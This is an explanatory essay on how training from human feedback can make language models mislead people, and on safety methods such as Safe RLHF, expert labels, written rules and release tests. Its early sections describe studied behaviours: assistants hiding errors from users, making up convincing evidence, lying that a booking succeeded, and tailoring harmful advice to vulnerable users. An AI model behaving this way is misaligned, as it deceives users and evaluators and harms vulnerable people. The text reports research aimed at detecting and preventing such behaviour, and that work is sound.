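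The drivers are worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts another point because the user would want to know about it. Suppose the installation works half the time. If it works, the total is 11 whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. If it fails, the total is −4 if the assistant shows the error and −5 if it hides it.

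When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If they think these are equally likely, the log seems worth the average of −5 and 1, which is −2. That is better than the −4 they would assign to a visible error. The table shows the average value of each policy.

| What the assistant does after installing the drivers | True value | Value as it appears to the user |
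|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

With enough of this user's comparisons, RLHF would therefore produce a system that hides errors. With these numbers, hiding errors looks better even to a suspicious user, unless they are more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

More suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the assistant should install the drivers and stop, for 1 point. If the user is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and showing the likely error is actually worth −2.5, but it looks like the best option, so the assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that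 when RLHF learns the wrong policy because people see only part of what happened, the policy makes its results look better than they are, gives up too much value to make a good impression, or does both. The same applies to DPO.

These examples are deliberately simple and use a simulated user, but the situation is common. A chatbot that searches the web or fills in forms does much of its work where the user can't see it, as Kongsilp's simulated customer-service assistant did.

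The obvious remedy is to show evaluators more of what the assistant did. The assistant in the example could not gain from hiding errors if the software recorded them all in a log that the assistant could not change. When a full log is too long to read, a developer could check a small sample thoroughly and the rest partially. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the system about what it did, but this requires a way to get reliable answers.

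Another remedy is to have the training algorithm account for what the user could see. This led to the right policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong one, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA example where installation succeeds 50% of the time. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the algorithm can't infer from the user's choices how much they value each kind of success separately. The method also requires the developer to know what users believe when they see a silent log, which will vary from person to person.

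### Wrong answers that convince people

Even when evaluators can see all the evidence, they may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to detect. They first trained 7-billion-parameter models to imitate worked examples, then trained them further with RLHF. The two tasks were answering questions about a long passage, with an argument for each answer, and writing computer programs.

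For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

Evaluators then judged whether the models' answers were correct, and earned more for judging correctly. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

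| Task and training reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

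The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the share that were correct barely changed. Reduced effort alone does not explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it.

The models had become better at making mistakes look convincing. Before RLHF, they sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they made up was more believable. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, a faulty program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. A faulty program from before RLHF had passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

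Later work casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The model answering the questions saw only a short excerpt from the beginning of each, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these excerpts contained too little information to identify the right answer. Training could therefore do little to make the answers more accurate, though it could make the arguments more persuasive. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short.

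Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF instead of falling as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended on other details of the experiment besides the cut passages.

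Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can encourage systems to mislead people, but they argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment does not show how often this happens in a well-designed training process. A member of Wen's team told them that the limited information was a deliberate feature of realistic human evaluation, but the original paper does not mention it.

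A developer who left the passage out of the reward model's input can easily fix that mistake, but ordinary users normally lack some of the information they need to judge an answer. A tenant comparing two letters does not usually have the relevant laws at hand, so a reward model trained on tenants' choices may learn to reward what sounds legally convincing, even if the developer shows it every law. Wen and colleagues' results are still a useful warning about this kind of feedback, but their numbers are not a good estimate of its effect.

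Both groups' results support checking answers against facts. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead of for scoring well with a reward model, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. Such checks work well for code with thorough tests or questions with known answers. For the letter to the landlord, a program could check whether a cited law exists, but a lawyer might have to decide whether it applies.

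An AI assistant could also help evaluators by criticising answers or suggesting tests. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tried such tools on subtly misleading mistakes. They did test a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had sabotaged, but little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with RLHF.

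### Treating vulnerable users differently

A chatbot that learns from its users can also earn approval by adapting to the person giving the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

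When every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreed with extreme political views, and played down the risks of harmful actions users were considering. In a booking task, users could not see that the booking system had returned an error, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking.

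The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and give them that encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target them without those descriptions.

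Even when 98 of 100 users prefer good advice, a chatbot can still give harmful advice to the two who prefer it. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the answer they want and takes away 1 point for the other. Good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.96 points, harmful advice for everyone earns −0.96, and giving each user what they want earns 1. That is only 0.04 points more than good advice for everyone, but the reward includes no penalty for giving harmful advice to users who want it.

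The researchers' remedies had mixed results. They added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even though it improved scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

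Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the changes. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. A developer would have been more likely to notice the problem by reading training conversations, particularly those with vulnerable users.

The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how likely it is in a real product. All the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful advice. Real users also give feedback much less often. At the rate Meta reported for heart reactions, a million messages would produce about 1,000 of them, and only about 20 would come from a vulnerable 2% of users if they reacted as often as everyone else. That may be too few for a chatbot to learn from, but a large product can collect billions of messages.

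Paid annotators reduce the risk of targeting because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on most people. Personal models increase the risk, and Williams and colleagues expect worse effects if a company trains a separate add-on for each user.

Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the chatbot for results up to ten steps ahead instead of one or two. The training was unstable, and the behaviour did not become much more harmful. The researchers expect better long-term training methods to make manipulation more effective, since a chatbot could then learn to influence what people want over many conversations. Long-term measures of success are therefore safer if they track something the chatbot can't easily influence, such as whether a booking exists.

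### Mistakes in demonstrations

Demonstrations don't reward a system for winning approval, but they do teach it the expert's mistakes. If an expert cites an outdated law in 5% of example letters, a chatbot that copies the expert well will do so in about 5% of its own. Imitation can also add new mistakes. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model already made up evidence before RLHF, when it had learned only from worked examples. When Chandna and colleagues tested the released version of that model, it chose answer B 88.5% of the time, so it had learned how to present an argument but not how to work out which answer was right.

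Comparisons can make an expert's mistakes more common. Suppose letters that cite the outdated law sound more confident, and tenants prefer them 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.5. With β = 0.2, RLHF multiplies the odds of such letters by about 12, raising their share from 5% to 39%. If a housing lawyer corrected the examples first, the chatbot would rarely write such letters at the start, but tenants' choices would still favour the ones that remained.

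## What comparisons leave out in safety-relevant tasks

A tenant can usually correct a letter that cites an outdated law. But suppose the same tenant, still without heating, asks the chatbot whether they can warm the bedroom with a charcoal barbecue. Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, an odorless gas that can kill everyone in the room. This is a safety-relevant task, meaning that serious errors are rare, are hard or impossible to undo, and may harm people who weren't asked for their preferences, such as the tenant's children. Each of these features makes comparisons a less reliable guide.

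### Errors too rare to show up

If one answer in 100,000 is seriously harmful, ten million answers include 100 harmful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of heart reactions, users reacted to about 0.1% of messages. At that rate, those 100 harmful answers would get 0.1 reactions on average. Meta would need about 100 million messages to get one reaction to a harmful answer, and 100 billion to get 1,000. Users might react more often to harmful answers, but a user who likes a harmful suggestion may well click the heart.

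Some harms could plausibly occur in one of every 100,000 answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a chatbot answered 2% of those messages badly, one in 100,000 of all its answers would be a bad answer to a person at risk.

Training has the same difficulty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that RLHF usually learns from answers the model itself generates, which rarely include its worst ones. If a bad answer occurs once in 100,000 samples and the model writes eight answers to each prompt, only about one group of eight in 12,500 will contain it. DPO may not teach a model to avoid bad answers that are missing from the training dataset.

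Automatic searches can return mostly false alarms when harmful answers are rare. If ten million messages include 100 harmful answers, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 99 harmful answers, along with about 100,000 false alarms.

Comparisons of everyday chats can also miss a large safety improvement. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases where the user might harm others, though OpenAI does not give the starting rates. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. OpenAI ran that comparison to check that the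 notes did no damage, but a company choosing between the two versions by everyday preferences alone would have had no reason to keep the notes.

### The less dangerous of two dangerous options

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about using a barbecue indoors, and it offers two answers. One suggests opening a window slightly, and the other suggests opening the door. Following either could be fatal. Even a fire officer comparing them can only say which is less dangerous, and training then makes that answer more likely. Because the reward scale has no zero point, no number of such comparisons can show that both answers are unacceptable.

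Comparisons also give little information about how bad an error is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% preference rate implies a reward gap of 4.6, whether people are choosing a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one or a warning about carbon monoxide over the dangerous advice.

The people at risk may have no say in the feedback. A tenant's children do not compare the system's answers, and a visitor's child does not choose how close to them a robot carries hot coffee. Hostile users can also give misleading feedback.

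Robots have a further problem because someone has to generate the options, and sometimes carry them out, before anyone can compare them. To learn how far its owner wants it to stay from a child, a robot without a good simulator would have to try a distance that may be too short. A simulator avoids this only if it predicts how both the child and the robot will move.

### Giving harm its own score

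Safe RLHF is the best-known attempt to add the information that comparisons leave out. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Paid annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a separate cost model, C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. For each labelled answer y, its loss includes the term

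$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(y)\big)$$

where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. If the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of −1, this term is 1.31. If it gives the answer a cost of 2, the term falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, which gives the scale the fixed point that rankings alone cannot provide.

Dai and colleagues wanted the most helpful policy whose every answer had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

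$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0$$

The developer can make the limit stricter by raising d. During training, the algorithm multiplies the cost by a number λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers λ once the average cost is within the limit.

After three rounds of labelling and training, annotators judged 2.45% of the model's answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Human evaluators' ratings correspond to the final model beating the original in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training set. The fall in harmful answers is therefore due to this search and the new labels as well as the limit.

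Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, but on only 62% of overall preferences that combined the two.

### How approval can buy back safety

A simpler method adds the scores together with fixed weights, as Meta did with its rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The following invented scores for answers about the barbecue show this method's weakness.

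| Answer | Approval | Danger | Approval minus danger | Allowed if danger must be 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of carbon monoxide and suggests an electric heater | 2 | −1 | 3 | Yes |
| Says the barbecue is fine with a window open | 5 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Says the same in a warmer, more sympathetic tone | 7 | 3 | 4 | No |

The weighted sum scores the warning above the blunt version of the bad advice. But training optimises for higher scores, and once it produces the sympathetic version, the bad advice outscores the warning without being any safer. Doubling the weight on danger would put the warning ahead again, 4 to 1, but only until training produced a version of the bad advice with another 3 points of approval. A hard limit on danger in each answer would rule out the bad advice regardless of its approval. Training on Meta's hearts encouraged this trade of safety for approval, since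 the resulting reward model gave valid refusals lower scores.

Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Moderate weights still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4.

Safe RLHF's limit applies to the average cost across answers, however, so individual answers can still exceed it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets the limit although one answer is unsafe. An extremely safe answer about a recipe could therefore offset dangerous advice about a barbecue.

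Their remedy counts every negative cost as zero, so the average in the example becomes 2.5 and the unsafe answer still counts. With Alpaca as the starting model, this raised the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe from 90.58% with Safe RLHF to 96.08%. GPT-4, used to evaluate answers to a partly different set of prompts, rated only 72% safe, up from 51%. The GPT-4 result is better evidence because the cost model had also guided the training.

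In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that a limit on average harm can permit severe failures. For example, if 1% of answers have a harm score of 9 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.09, which is below a limit of 0.1. They instead limit the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model worse by more than a set amount, with a target of 5% in their main tests.

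Researchers fine-tuned three models on data in which half the examples were harmful, comparing ordinary fine-tuning with a method meant to preserve the starting model's safety. On a task about the sentiment of film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 35% to 55% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while their method kept it at 34%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share was 79% before fine-tuning, 91% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78% with their method. Both results meet the method's aim, but the Llama model remained unsafe because that aim is relative to the starting model.

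The limit also made the Qwen model less accurate on school mathematics problems. It got 63% right after ordinary fine-tuning but only 27% with the limit. Other methods allowed higher accuracy but also more harm.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy and can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A developer could use a stricter weighting for medical advice than for general chat. But every method of this kind depends on the cost model. If the cost model gives the sympathetic barbecue advice a cost of −1, even a hard limit on each answer will let it through.

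### Safety judgements and examples from experts

Experts can supply the labels for a cost model, and they can write a safe answer when every answer the chatbot offers is dangerous. For its 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI had help from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers to mental-health prompts while others rated the safety of the model's answers.

Clinicians then compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers about severe mental-health symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These are the company's own figures. They don't show how much the experts' work contributed, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

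An expert's time costs far more than a user's click, but experts can concentrate on difficult cases. Reviewing 1,000 hard cases at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If 20% of them produce a harmful answer, the review yields 200 labelled examples of harmful answers. Collecting 200 from users at the rates above would take 20 billion messages.

Experts often disagree, though. The clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and random guessing between two labels would give 50%. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight factors. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the lowest acceptable value. They disagreed most about suicide and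 self-harm.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. If one gives an answer 5 out of 5 for sending the user straight to a crisis line, and another gives it 2 for ending the conversation, the average of 3.5 represents neither view. Always following the most cautious expert is not safe either. Jafari and colleagues warn that a flat refusal can leave someone in crisis without help.

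Three people are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree, but a larger study found similar disagreement. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) collected 488 ratings of worrying chatbot behaviour from 27 clinicians. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same items was only 0.41. The correlation between an AI judge's ratings and an individual clinician's was 0.49, so the disagreement doesn't rule out automatic checks.

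More specific questions may increase agreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found substantial agreement once clinicians had specified criteria for answering people with symptoms of psychosis, although non-experts applied them. In the barbecue example, "Does the answer tell the tenant not to burn charcoal indoors?" should produce more agreement than "How safe is this answer from 1 to 5?"

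Good demonstrations can also lose their effect if the company keeps rewarding the model for user approval, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. Demonstrations give the model a safe answer to copy, but later training can still reward other answers.

### Written rules

A company can write rules for what is unacceptable and have a language model apply them to each answer. It can then use the verdicts to train its AI system or to block an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reads a developer's policy along with the content it judges. The developer can change the policy without collecting new labels or retraining the model, which is useful when a new danger appears.

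This flexibility reduces accuracy. On OpenAI's internal test with several policies, the larger version got 46.3% right and GPT-5 got 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A company might therefore start with a written rule and replace it with a trained classifier once experts have labelled enough cases.

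Models may also apply the same rule differently when its wording changes. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small models judge records of AI agents' behaviour. They then reworded the safety policy, and three human annotators checked that its meaning had not changed. The rewording changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the original prompt did. Between 18% and 43% of all the changes came from such rewording and affected cases that were clear to people. When the researchers made the policy more lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts did depend on the policy's content. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was no less consistent after rewording than when given the same prompt again, but 31% of its changes were still unreasonable.

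The rules themselves can be incomplete. A rule against barbecues indoors doesn't cover a camping stove, while a rule against burning any fuel indoors forbids even a properly installed wood stove. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested companies' written principles with over 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. It found contradictions and gaps, and models broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where twelve leading models disagreed strongly. Developers can therefore use disagreement between models to find rules that need clarifying before an accident happens.

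More detailed rules can cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. *RUBAS* (2026) uses yes-or-no criteria for whether an agent chose a safe tool, gave it safe instructions, responded safely and was helpful. A developer who combines these criteria into one weighted reward has to make sure helpfulness cannot offset a safety failure.

### Emergency stops and release tests

When an owner presses the emergency stop because the robot is swinging hot coffee towards a child, the robot learns that the motion was unacceptable without having to compare it with another. Some learning methods subtract a penalty from the reward after each stop, while others treat the motion that led to the stop as having broken a limit. With a penalty of 10, the robot may still repeat the motion if it expects to gain 12 from a faster delivery, whereas a limit rules the motion out.

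Bıyık reports that learning from interventions has improved safety and efficiency, but he criticises methods that treat every intervention alike. These methods need to distinguish whether an owner stopped the robot because of its speed, the tilt or how close it was to a child. People supervising robots don't always notice danger and act in time, so the robot also needs fixed limits on speed and force. Otherwise, preventing burns depends entirely on the owner stepping in.

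A developer can catch other problems before release if a failed test is enough to block the new version. Until the GPT-4o episode, the safety tests that could block a ChatGPT update mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. After the episode, it committed to blocking releases over such problems even when users' reactions look good and the evidence is hard to quantify. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

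Ordinary prompts are a poor way to test for rare harm. A developer would need about 300,000 random prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot gives a harmful answer less than once in 100,000 times. OpenAI therefore builds its tests from difficult cases. On more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, the earlier GPT-5 met the company's standards 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. Developers can use these tests to compare versions on the chosen cases, but not to estimate how often people will come to harm.

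The 92% also came from an automatic grader applying the same written guidelines that OpenAI used to improve the model, so the clinicians' separate judgements are an important check.

### Harms that experts did not foresee

Experts can only write rules and tests for dangers they think of. Users may discover others, as they helped do with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI later admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier. It concluded that real-world use helps reveal subtle problems, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

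This is a good argument for listening to users, but the company can do that without using their approval as a reward. One message from a tenant who followed the chatbot's advice and woke up with a headache and a sounding alarm matters more than a thousand heart reactions. The company could ask an expert to check the advice, write a safe answer, search for similar failures and add the case to its release tests. A single report is then enough to change the system, even though it would have almost no influence on a reward model trained on millions of reactions.

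Such reports arrive only after someone has been in danger, and people who die or never learn what made them ill cannot send one. Other people affected, such as the tenant's neighbours, may not use the chatbot at all. A company that wants to hear from them needs to let people report harm without an account or a copy of the conversation.
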